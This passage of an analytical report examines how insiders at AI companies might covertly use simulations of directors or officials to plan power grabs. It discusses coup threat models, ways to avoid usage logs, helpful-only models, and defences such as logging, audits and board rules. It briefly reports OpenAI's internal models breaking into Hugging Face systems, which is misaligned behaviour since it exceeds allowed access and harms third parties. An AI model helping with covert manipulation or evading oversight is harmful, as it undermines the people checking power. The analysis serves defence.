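Now suppose the target knows that the planner tried 20 arguments and presented the best. If the attempts were independent, at least one would be convincing almost every time when the claim is true, and 88% of the time when it is false. The strength of the evidence falls from 4 to about 1.1, and the target's belief in the claim rises only from 20% to 22%. This doesn't apply to an argument the target can check, and many people would not reason this carefully. But a sensible official has good reason to distrust an argument that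 someone selected for its effect on them.

A target who sees through the attempt can also act against it, for example by warning colleagues, looking for another bidder or pretending to agree to learn more. A person's public record contains few examples of how they behave when they know someone is trying to manipulate them, and the backtest of the simulated Fed did not test responses to pressure either.

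If the best strategy fails, the planner can't simply move on to the second-best. The simulation starts afresh for each test, so it doesn't account for the real director remembering the first attempt.

### When a small advantage is enough

A planner may not need a good simulation, only one that is better than nothing. In the first table, trying 100 strategies on the weak simulation raises the chance of success from 2.3% to 6.4%. A charity that did this for each of 1,000 possible donors would win over about 64 instead of 23, and the failures would do it little harm.

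*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Berkman Klein Center, 2024) summarises an analysis of 146 advertising experiments that US political campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020. It was difficult to predict which advertisements would persuade people, and experiments helped campaigns find them. Most of the benefit went to campaigns with enough money to show the winning advertisements widely. However, these campaigns tested their advertisements on real people, and could succeed even if many viewers ignored them.

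Someone trying to take control of an institution may get only one attempt, and a 6.4% chance of success leaves about a 94% chance of failure. If they fail, they could lose their job or face a criminal investigation. For the attempt to be worthwhile on average, the gain from success would have to be about 43 times the loss from failure without a simulation, and about 15 times with the weak simulation. Cheap rehearsals could therefore lead to more attempts, even if most of them fail. Planners who take the winning score at face value would try even more often, and their failed attempts could also do harm.

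### Predicting the choice or preparing for it

Choosing a strategy requires the simulation to rank strategies correctly. Preparing for a meeting is easier, because the target's real objections only have to appear somewhere in the simulation's output. If each run has a 10% chance of producing a particular objection, 30 independent runs will miss it only about 4% of the time. Irrelevant objections take the planner some time to read, while a wrong prediction can make the whole attempt fail. This is why simulated justices could help an advocate by covering most of the legal issues, even though they gave in too easily.

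Preparation also remains more useful if the target changes, since someone with answers to twenty objections can use whichever ones they need. But the runs still share errors, so if an objection depends on a private promise that isn't in the prompt, running more simulations is unlikely to reveal it. A list of objections also doesn't show which one will decide the vote.

A trusted adviser who knows the target may be better at both tasks. No adviser could carefully judge a thousand strategies, but judging a few might be enough. If the adviser's judgements had a correlation of 0.5 with the true payoffs, choosing the adviser's favourite of seven strategies would gain 0.68σ, slightly more than choosing from a thousand with the weak simulation. The adviser may also know about the private promise.

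Human judgement has limits too. The campaign experiments show how hard it is to guess what will persuade people. In Green's studies of conflicts, unaided experts did little better than chance, while students acting out the roles did much better. The planner's allies may share the planner's view of the dispute, and colleagues may be reluctant to criticise a plan as harshly as the target would.

Using the simulation and the adviser together can work better than using either alone. Suppose the weak simulation cuts a thousand strategies to ten, and the adviser then picks the one that looks best. If their errors are unrelated, the expected gain is about 1.3σ, compared with 0.77σ if the adviser chooses from ten random strategies. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar approach for testing AI agents, in which simulators make broad comparisons and people check a smaller set. A planner with something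 to hide takes a risk by asking people, who may refuse to help or may warn the target.

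## What advantage would an insider at an AI company have?

An insider is someone at an AI company with access to models or computing power that outsiders lack. The best-known warning about insiders is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. In it, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country.

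### The argument about exclusive access

Davidson and his coauthors warn that a few company leaders or officials might control AI that surpasses top human experts at strategy, persuasion and hacking, while everyone else has something weaker. If rivals had equally good AI, they could keep each other in check. But the coauthors expect access to narrow for several reasons. Rising costs may leave only one or two companies able to build the most advanced models. AI companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and once AI can do AI research, fewer employees will need access. A chief executive might also demand a version without restrictions or monitoring, and direct computing power to private projects.

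Forethought suggests that in politics, such an AI could advise its user on which deals to make, alliances to form and positions to take. The report's main text never mentions simulating opponents, but rehearsal is a natural extension of its argument, because an adviser choosing between deals has to predict how the other side will respond. However, Forethought acknowledges that it's unclear how much better than people AI would be at this work, and its argument is about systems far more capable than those of 2025.

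Davidson is more cautious in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He was surprised by recent studies showing that models were already very persuasive, though he thinks this makes sense in hindsight because their training text contains many conversations that show what persuades people. Strategic planning seems harder to learn because a model would need to try plans in a complicated political system and learn from how it responded, so Davidson expects it to arrive later than coding or mathematics. Simulated officials could supply some of that practice, but a model trained on them might learn only what works on the simulation.

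The interviewer also asked whether a head of state could seize power through exclusive access alone, without an army of loyal robots. Davidson called this "a lot less clear". He thought the most obvious use of a superior adviser would be to work out how to get loyal AI systems into the army and government.

### What outsiders already have

Organizations outside AI companies can also simulate specific people. The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a tool that lets CIA analysts talk to virtual presidents and prime ministers. The agency developed it over about two years to support its traditional profiles of leaders, which draw on spies' reports and public information. The article doesn't state whether the chatbot uses secret material, and it gives no accuracy figures. The CIA's chief technology officer praised how quickly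 and cheaply the agency had built the tool, but that doesn't show that the virtual leaders behave like the real ones.

Companies can buy simulations too. Three of the researchers behind the 1,052-person study founded Simile, which investors valued at $2 billion in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*). It had raised another $100 million less than six months earlier. The pharmacy chain CVS used 400,000 of Simile's simulated consumers to study how to get patients to take their medicine.

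A competitor, Aaru, builds simulated populations from public and licensed data. *AI开始预测人类* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, puts Aaru's value at nearly $1 billion and lists McDonald's and the accounting firm EY among its customers. Aaru reproduced a complex EY survey in one day, with results close to the original, but its forecast of the 2024 US election was wrong. One wrong forecast is weak evidence against the method, especially as the article gives no details of it, but reproducing a finished survey is also an easier test than predicting an event.

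Simile says its simulations are 85–99% accurate. Dina notes that these are the company's own figures but doesn't explain what they measure. The table compares them with results from research described earlier and from *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), which predicts how a whole group's answers are distributed.

| Source | What it measures | Result | Simple comparison |
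|---|---|---|---|
| Simile's own claim | Not explained | 85–99% | None given |
| Peng and colleagues | Closeness to each person's answers to new questions | 74.8% | 73.4% with no personal information |
| Dutch panel, GPT-5.4 | Exact match with each person's later answers | 53.1% | 47.8% with no personal information |
| European populations | Overlap between predicted and real answers of groups | 95.5% | 94.4% from the national figure |

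The last row shows how a figure above 95% can be true but unimpressive. The simulation misplaced about 4.5% of a group's answers, and assuming that every group answered like the whole country would have misplaced only about 5.6%. Simile's products may well be better than this comparison suggests, but a percentage without a baseline can't show that. Predicting groups can also be enough for a company selling market research, while someone planning to influence a board needs to predict individuals.

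Other tools are free or nearly free. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as the Qwen3.5-27B that Park and colleagues fine-tuned, and run it without the developer seeing what they do. Material about prominent people is also easy to collect in bulk. *InterviewSim* (2026) assembled more than 11,000 hours of interviews with 1,000 public figures from music, sport, science, business and other fields. That averages about 11 hours per person, several times the length of the interviews in the Park study. However, people speak less freely to a journalist than to researchers who have promised to protect their privacy.

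An insider's advantage is therefore whatever they can add to all this.

### Stronger unreleased models

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back models from the public. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Only Anthropic's staff, a few customers and organisations defending important software could use it. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, as Lawfare reported in October. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. A company's staff may get further ahead of the public the longer such a pause lasts.

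However, a restricted model isn't always more capable. According to Anthropic's November announcement, Claude Mythos 5.2, which only approved organisations can use, is the same underlying model as the generally available Claude Fable 5.2. The two have different safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but these matter little for simulating a director.

Early access to a stronger model might improve the simulations only slightly. Park and colleagues gave a series of OpenAI models the same interviews with 50 of their participants. Accuracy on survey questions rose by 5.0 percentage points from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to GPT-6.1 Sol, released in 2026. At that average pace, a model six months ahead of the public's would be about one point more accurate, though progress could speed up. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both got 70% right, while the participants themselves repeated 80% of their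 answers after two weeks. Because two companies' best models reached the same score, the information in the interviews may limit accuracy more than the model does.

Simulations that predicted survey answers better also weren't better at everything. Park and colleagues repeated five published psychology experiments with their participants and simulations, on topics such as how people assign blame and how power affects trust. The table compares simulations built from interviews.

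| | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of experimental effects, relative to participants' (median) | 3.3 times | 5.2 times | 1 |
| Spread of survey answers, relative to participants' | 0.93 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Survey answers repeated when asked again | 79% | 96% | 80–81% |

The older model was more like the participants on all three measures. The newer one seemed better at ranking the five effects by size, which is what someone choosing between strategies needs, but five experiments are too few to be sure. Neither model predicted choices in the money games well.

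Forethought's argument is about AI that outperforms every human expert, so these results don't refute it. Such a system might detect clues in a person's words that current models miss, but it still couldn't recover a private promise or a competing offer that left no trace in its data.

### Computing power

A planner can use computing power to let a model reason for longer, to run a larger model or to try more strategies. When Park and colleagues tried different levels of reasoning effort on 64 participants, accuracy didn't change. Model size also matters less than it used to. In the comparison of OpenAI models, the small GPT-4o mini was 6.8 points less accurate than GPT-4o, while the small GPT-6 Luna was 1.2 points less accurate than its full-size counterpart.

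Testing more strategies helps, but with diminishing returns. In the selection model described earlier, testing 1,000 strategies instead of 10 only about doubles the expected gain, and an outsider can afford to test 1,000.

Computing power might matter more for simulating a whole institution over months, with every member remembering and responding to the others. Forethought warns that sharing a model may not be enough if only a few people can afford the computing power to get the best results from it. So far, there is little sign that elaborate simulations are worth the extra computing power. In the simulated Fed, discussion among the members barely made the forecasts more accurate.

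### Freedom to fine-tune

Fine-tuning helped more than switching models. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on survey questions from 69.0% to 75.2%, above that of Claude Opus 5.5 without fine-tuning. Outsiders can do this on rented computers, since Park and colleagues trained only 117 million added parameters, equal to 0.43% of the model's size, in a single pass through the examples.

An insider could fine-tune a stronger model, but would still need the right examples. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned the same model using only demographic facts about each person, it reached just 62.2%. The examples also have to resemble the new case. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* found the 71% improvement on new conditions of a familiar study, but a smaller improvement on entirely new studies. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* puts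 the smaller improvement at 26%.

Fine-tuning a model on the target's own words requires no examples from other people. *InterviewSim* tested this with an open-weight model and found that the model picked up how the person talks but was less consistent with the facts than when it had the interviews in its prompt. An insider who fine-tuned a model on a director's emails might therefore get a convincing imitation that predicted the director's decisions less accurately than a model given the emails in its prompt.

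### Weaker filters

Forethought reports that employees at AI companies can use "helpful-only" models, which have few safeguards and rarely refuse a request. An insider could use one to help plan blackmail, which a public model might refuse to do. But safeguards limit what a user can ask for, and there is no evidence that removing them makes a simulated person more accurate. Many rehearsals would look like ordinary preparation for a meeting, so a public model would probably not refuse them. Outsiders who want no safeguards at all can use an open-weight model.

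Safety training may make simulated people too polite, so a model without it might be better at playing someone vindictive or corrupt. But a helpful-only model is still trained to be helpful, so it may agree with the user just as readily. Insiders could instead use an earlier version that has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares models before and after assistant training and finds that they have different strengths in simulating opinions. Developers of open-weight models often publish the earlier version too, so this option isn't exclusive to insiders either.

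The larger benefit may be secrecy. Someone who rehearses on a commercial model leaves a record with the company that runs it. A senior insider might be able to avoid that record or control who sees it, while still using a frontier model. An outsider who wants the same privacy has to use a somewhat weaker model.

### Private data about the target

Personal data made the largest difference in the Park study. The figures show how many percentage points each change added to survey accuracy.

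| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 (average over five kinds of personal data) | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol (interviews, 50 people) | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' answers | 6.2 |
| Demographics to interviews plus survey answers (Claude Opus 5.5) | 12.4 |

The benefits of a better model and better data seem to add up without reinforcing each other. Switching from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 improved simulations with the richest data by only 0.2 points more than those with demographics, a difference that could be due to chance.

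This suggests that data is the most valuable thing an insider could have, but insiders differ in how much of it they can access. An engineer with access to an unreleased model may never have met the directors. A chief executive has years of messages and meeting records but may need engineers to set up the simulation, who could object or report it. Forethought worries that AI will eventually do the engineers' work, which would remove that obstacle.

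None of these studies built simulations from colleagues' messages or meeting minutes. The nearest evidence is the work mentioned earlier on records of everyday computer use. Messages record real decisions and disagreements, so they may reveal more about behaviour than interviews do. They could also improve predictions where interviews failed, as in the money games, but nobody has shown this.

Data helps most when it covers the subject of the decision. In an early analysis of 100 participants with GPT-4o, survey-based simulations got 64% of questions right when the researchers removed only the question they were predicting, and 60% when they also removed the other questions in the same section. Simulations based on demographics got 56% right in the full sample, so roughly half the benefit of the survey answers came from closely related questions. Ten years of a director's messages about budgets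 may be little help in predicting how they would respond to an attempt to remove the chair.

An executive's records are also biased, because they mostly show how people behave towards someone who can often promote or dismiss them. They contain much less about what those people say to each other when the executive is absent, and opposition would form in those conversations.

An AI company may hold another kind of data few other organisations have: its customers' conversations with its chatbot. If an official used the chatbot to think through a difficult decision, the conversation could include doubts the official had told nobody else. Company policies and privacy law restrict who can read such conversations, and no published study tests whether they improve a simulation of the person. In the most worrying case, an insider might not need a simulation, because they could read in the conversation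 itself that the official is afraid of losing their job.

Large numbers of conversations could also make simulated people in general more realistic. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, people preferred an assistant trained with a simulated user only when the researchers had fine-tuned that user on real people's messages. An AI company has far more such messages than any university. But most of them show people asking a machine for help, which is very different from a minister responding to a threat.

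### Would an insider's simulated board be unusually good?

An insider may have an advantage because they have a longer record of the people they want to simulate. After eight years on a board, an executive may have notes on hundreds of discussions, including who changed their mind and what was said just before. An outsider simulating the same board would have only a few biographies and press interviews. The insider could also test the simulation against the last year of meetings and correct the profiles that led to poor predictions. Seven past ratings from each smoker were enough to help a simulation choose messages that the smoker would rate highly, and an executive could have many more examples of what a colleague found convincing.

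The insider also knows facts that can decide negotiations, such as which director wants to retire and which two no longer speak to each other. Including these facts in the prompt would let the insider avoid some of the largest gaps in an outsider's simulation.

Against this, a person who knows all these things can already predict their colleagues fairly well. The simulation is useful only for what it adds to that judgement. Suppose the insider's own ratings of a set of strategies have a correlation of *a* with how well the strategies would really work, the simulation's scores have a correlation of *s*, and the two sets of ratings have a correlation of *c* with each other. The best weighted combination of the two then has a correlation of *R* with the real results:

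R² = (a² + s² − 2 × a × s × c) ÷ (1 − c²)

The values in the table are invented. In three of the rows, the errors in the planner's judgement and in the simulation are unrelated.

| Planner | Own judgement (a) | Simulation (s) | Overlap (c) | Combined (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, public record | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Insider, public record | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Insider, private records | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
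| Insider, simulation that repeats the insider's views | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The simulation raises the outsider's correlation from 0.2 to 0.43, while private records raise the insider's from 0.5 to 0.69. The insider is still ahead, but much of that lead comes from knowing the people involved, an advantage executives had before language models existed.

The last row shows how an insider could gain nothing. An executive who thinks a director is timid will probably describe the director that way in the profile, and the simulated director will then behave timidly. The result repeats the executive's own opinion but looks like independent confirmation. Using raw messages instead of a written profile would reduce this problem, though someone would still have to choose which messages to include.

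### Decisions that happen only once

A long record also contains few examples of the decisions that matter most. A board may vote hundreds of times on budgets and appointments, usually unanimously, and vote on removing its chief executive once in a decade or never. Correctly predicting three such removal votes wouldn't rule out poor accuracy, because a method that was right only 37% of the time would still get all three right about 5% of the time. Even ten correct predictions out of ten would be compatible, by the same 5% standard, with a true accuracy of 74%. Hundreds of correctly predicted budget votes wouldn't show that a simulation can predict a removal vote, because people may act differently when their jobs or the law are at stake.

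Attempts to seize power are harder still to predict. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes the political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory that military coups succeed when officers come to expect that other officers will go along. Most officers want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so a minority can win even if most officers privately oppose it, and a plot with wide support can fail if nobody expects it to succeed. A simulation would therefore need to capture what each officer thinks the others will do, which can change within hours. A simulation based on years of private messages might accurately capture what every officer thinks of the government and still fail to predict the outcome.

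An insider can update the simulation after each conversation with a colleague, based on how that person really reacted, while an outsider may get only one meeting. This makes an insider's simulation more useful for gradual persuasion over months than for a single confrontation, though colleagues also have more time to notice a gradual effort.

### Is there a documented case?

Neither Forethought's report nor the coverage of the CIA, Simile and Aaru describes anyone at an AI company rehearsing on simulated colleagues, directors or officials to gain power over them. The closest documented uses are Katyal's preparation for a public hearing at the Supreme Court and the CIA's use of virtual leaders to study foreign governments.

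The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Someone with the right access could rehearse alone in an evening, and others might see only a well-prepared argument at the next board meeting.

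## What could prevent or expose such rehearsals, or give the other side the same tools?

A rehearsal is hard to prevent because the planner does it in private, typing arguments into a chat window and reading the replies without contacting anyone. A record of the session would look like preparation for an important meeting.

Rehearsals with simulated people are usually legitimate. Lawyers practise on simulated judges, and governments run crisis exercises in which models play foreign leaders. Stanford HAI suggests using simulations to test how people would react to public health messages or economic shocks. A ban on simulating real people would stop all of these uses. The worrying rehearsals are covert ones aimed at people whose job is to check the user's power, such as the directors who can dismiss a chief executive or the officials who regulate a company. The prompt for a covert rehearsal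 may look the same as a legitimate one, because it need not reveal the user's relationship to the target or whether the target knows about the rehearsal.

### Consent and personal data

Park and colleagues set up two levels of access to their 1,052 simulated people. Researchers have open access to combined answers on fixed tasks, such as the General Social Survey, but restricted access to individual answers on open tasks. The safeguards, modelled partly on those of genome banks, also include audits of use, agreements that rule out commercial use and a right for participants to withdraw.

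The restriction applies to the right activity, since rehearsing means putting new questions to one simulated individual, but it protects only the volunteers. The researchers also published their code so that others could build simulations from their own data, and people who do that haven't agreed to any audits.

Stanford HAI's policy brief warns of harm from over-reliance on simulations, loss of privacy and damage to reputation, and asks policymakers and researchers to develop monitoring and consent procedures. Consent is not yet standard even in research. For *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025), researchers simulated political figures and ordinary users from their public posts on X, without explicit informed consent. They see no clear solution, because invented users would protect privacy but only real people's data can show whether a simulation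 is realistic.

Data-protection law goes further, at least in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their preferences, reliability or behaviour. In the 2017 *Nowak* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data can include opinions and assessments about a person. Both a prediction of how a named director will vote and the speeches it is based on therefore probably count as personal data. Anyone who builds such a profile needs a lawful basis. Using political opinions requires an additional justification, such as explicit consent or that the person has clearly made them public.

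A builder who didn't get the data from the person must normally inform that person within a month. That would end a covert rehearsal, but the law has exceptions, including one that applies when notice would seriously impair the purpose of the processing.

The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activities. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of chat agents that imitate real people, notes that this exemption puts a person's use of their own correspondence outside the law's scope but doesn't amount to permission. It adds that the exemption is unlikely to cover a research deployment. An executive who simulates colleagues to keep control of a company would probably find it just as hard to claim the exemption.

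Rules against such simulations are hard to enforce. The system in *Who are you?* needed only an archive of the person's texts, a personality questionnaire and a written self-description, with no model training or special hardware. The target supplied the last two, but someone building a simulation in secret could try using the archive alone. Under the GDPR, a director can demand a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them, which might expose a simulation. But the director has to suspect something first, and the company can easily delete a prompt.

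### What AI providers allow

Three large providers publish rules relevant to simulating real people: Anthropic's *Usage Policy*; OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November; and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

| Company | Forbidden profiling | Forbidden imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compiling dossiers "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target" | Impersonation to "mislead audiences about its origin" |
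| OpenAI | Rating or sorting people by their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data" | Using a likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" |
| Google | "using personal data or biometrics without legally-required consent" | Impersonation "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive" |

The rules on imitation hardly apply to a private rehearsal, because the only person talking to the simulation knows what it is, so nobody is deceived.

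The rules on profiling come closer. OpenAI includes profiling in its ban on evaluating people by their traits, and also bans lobbying and manipulation. Read literally, this could cover a simulated regulator, but also a lawyer's simulated judge, and OpenAI gives no example involving simulated people. Anthropic ties most of its bans to a harmful purpose, but a broader one forbids targeting people without their consent by monitoring their communications or associations, including "through analysis of previously collected data". An executive who gave Claude several years of a colleague's emails might break that rule. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* applies a similar ban to agents that track people's online activities, which could affect how a planner collects a target's public record.

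Governments may get different terms. Anthropic can adapt its restrictions in contracts with some government customers, and OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners, including for intelligence work.

None of the three policies mentions its company's own staff. Anthropic's applies to anyone who submits inputs to its "products or services", which on a plain reading includes an employee using Claude at work, but an unreleased model may not count as a product. The policy is also designed for customers. It forms part of their contract with the company under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), and its listed penalties are warnings, limits and loss of access. Those penalties would do little to deter an executive with authority over the people who impose them. Staff presumably also have to follow employment contracts and internal rules, but the public policies don't show whether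 these cover rehearsals.

Anthropic has a team that monitors use of its models and enforces its policy, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic or any other provider has ever stopped a rehearsal.

Developers who release models for others to run have less control. *OdysSim* (2026) released its model, which is trained to simulate human behaviour, with a research-oriented licence and guidance on discouraged uses. It lists tailored manipulation among the possible misuses and states that the model is not a tool for representing any specific person. Once someone has a copy of a model, terms like these mainly restrain people who already intend to follow them.

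### Rules and records inside AI companies

Forethought proposes adding rules against AI-assisted coups to model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave and that developers train it to follow. It also proposes that models alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. Neither measure would catch many rehearsals, because the prompt is the only evidence of why a model is being asked to play a director, and a careful planner would leave out the purpose.

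Keeping records of use is more promising. Forethought notes that some misuse closely resembles legal activities such as lobbying, and that a pattern may appear only over many sessions. It therefore recommends that companies log internal use and review the logs alongside information about each user's role. A reviewer might then notice that one executive had tried 300 approaches on the same simulated director, although each session looked harmless.

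Such a review would raise many false alarms. Suppose staff run 10,000 sessions a year in which a model plays a real person, and ten of these are covert rehearsals. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would produce about 209 alerts, 200 of them false. That is about four alerts a week, which a small team could investigate if it had the authority to ask a senior executive for an explanation.

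That authority is the difficult part. Forethought warns that security must hold against even the most senior insiders, and suggests requiring several people to approve access to models without safeguards. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes an audit team under a chief audit executive, made up of employees and outside auditors with different levels of access to sensitive information. In many large companies, the head of internal audit reports to the board as well as to management. At an AI company, an audit head with the same reporting line would tell the board about a rehearsal, and board members would be its most likely targets.

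AI companies' safeguards for internal use of their models vary. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one company reported logging all inputs and outputs from internal use and keeping them for at least 30 days. Two let only staff with a research need use helpful-only models. Another had no formal risk-management requirements for internal use. OpenAI selected none of the listed safeguards and referred to its public framework, which requires extra protection for models at its highest capability level. The companies reported these practices themselves and may have changed them since.

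Regulators could ask AI companies for better information about how their internal models are used. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies report how many people can use each kind of internal model, including versions with fewer safeguards. The reports would also cover whether the company logs every interaction and checks the logs for unusual patterns. The paper recommends giving these details to regulators in confidence, because publishing them could help a malicious insider.

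They find a legal basis for such reports in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. However, the two state laws concern catastrophic risks and set no minimum standard for a company's safeguards. Delaney and colleagues describe the outcomes as sabotage of AI research, stolen models, and misuse such as bioweapons and large cyberattacks. A company could report fully on all these risks without mentioning simulated directors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) is somewhat more relevant because it names concentration of power within AI companies as one of its concerns.

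*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside evaluators have worked inside two AI companies. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how OpenAI's internal models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access.

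These visits are the best evidence that independent reviewers can find problems a company has missed, but they examined the behaviour of AI agents, not staff. At OpenAI, the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and OpenAI could redact most non-public information from their report. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a narrower right to redact. They also recommend that a senior employee be responsible for the company's response and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. If the planner is the chief executive, that employee may be under pressure to keep quiet, so evaluators would need to be able to report directly to the board.

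A planner can also keep a rehearsal out of the company's records by running an open-weight model on a private computer. The simulation would be only slightly less accurate, because better models have improved simulations less than better information about the person has. Controls on data may therefore achieve more than controls on models. A company could restrict who can export directors' messages, board minutes or customers' conversations with its chatbot, and log each export. That wouldn't stop an executive from using what they remember or already have in their own inbox.

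### Giving overseers the same models

Forethought thinks companies should typically share strategic AI capabilities widely, so that the small group controlling advanced AI doesn't have exclusive access to it. If making these capabilities public would be too dangerous, it thinks companies should still give them to employees, board members, auditors, and representatives of all political parties and of foreign governments.

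An overseer with a model as strong as the planner's could use it to look for flaws in a proposal, prepare questions and simulate the person making it, but the planner would keep other advantages, such as more time and information. A chief executive, for example, works at the company full time and knows the directors well, while an outside director may spend a few days a month on the job and see mainly what management provides.

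Wider access also gives more people the means to plan an attempt. Whether sharing helps then depends on two quantities:

successful attempts = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds

Sharing the model reduces the expected number of successful influence attempts only if the chance of success falls by a larger factor than the number of attempts rises. Suppose ten people would try under narrow access, each with a 6% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 0.6. If sharing raises the number of attempts to 30, and better-prepared targets reduce the chance of success to 2%, the expected number is still 0.6.

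Forethought replies that the right amount of sharing depends on the capability. It would not share military capabilities widely, and it would give cyber capabilities first to those defending critical systems. It considers strategic advice less dangerous to spread, because many people can use it for good purposes and broad access makes it harder for one actor to gain an overwhelming lead. Ten lobbyists who each win a minor concession may also do less damage than one person who takes over a government, so broad access could be worth accepting even if it led to more successful influence attempts overall, provided it made a takeover less likely.

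The argument for restricting strong models is even weaker for present-day rehearsals, because the ability to run them has already spread and restrictions would mostly hold back people who use commercial services. The argument would be stronger if a future model turned out to be much better at predicting individuals.

AI companies already sell access to most of their models. But there is no published example of a company giving its board or regulator an unreleased model to help them prepare for dealing with its executives, and no experiment has tested whether equal access protects a target.

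### What boards and officials can do

Boards and officials can defend themselves against a rehearsal without detecting it, because many of the useful defences are ordinary rules for making decisions under pressure.

Independent advice is the most familiar safeguard. When a controlling shareholder wants to buy the rest of a company, the independent directors often form a committee with its own lawyers and bankers. An adviser whom the planner didn't choose, and may not know about, is harder to include in a simulation. The adviser can also check facts, which protects the directors even if the presentation was perfectly tailored to them. Independent advice is commonly used to deal with conflicts of interest, but nobody has measured how well it works against rehearsed persuasion.

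Another established idea is to require time between a proposal and a vote. EU law similarly gives consumers 14 days to cancel most online purchases. If a board waits a week, its directors can compare what each of them heard in private, which could reveal that the planner made them different promises. Delay can do harm in a real emergency. It also gives the planner time to update the simulation with the directors' first reactions, so it works best if directors spend the time gathering information rather than holding more private meetings with the proposer.

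Dividing a decision among several people can greatly reduce a planner's chance of success. In the earlier example, a planner who used a weak simulation to choose the best of 100 strategies had a 6.4% chance of success with one person. If the planner needed votes from three of five directors, and each had an independent 6.4% chance of giving in, the chance of winning would be about 0.2%. But if four directors had already split evenly, the planner would need only the fifth, and the chance would again be 6.4%.

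Directors also influence one another, so persuading a respected chair may bring other votes. A majority vote protects a group only when most members would resist. If each of the five had a 60% chance of giving in, a majority would give in 68% of the time. The simulated Fed resisted private pressure on its chair, but largely because of its programmed voting rules.

Targets can also rehearse. A board expecting a difficult proposal from its chief executive could have a model play the executive, then list the arguments and threats that come up and agree on answers. Like an advocate practising on simulated justices, the board would prepare for possible arguments, which is easier than predicting the one the executive will choose. In the small study of conflict training, practice with simulated opponents changed how people negotiated, but the researchers did not test whether it made anyone harder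 to manipulate.

The board's simulations would be prone to the same errors as the planner's. Models playing governments in crisis exercises tended to be too reasonable, so a simulated executive might accept defeat where the real one would threaten to resign and take half the staff. Directors could guard against this by also having colleagues or outside advisers act out the dispute, which was the most accurate forecasting method in Green's studies.
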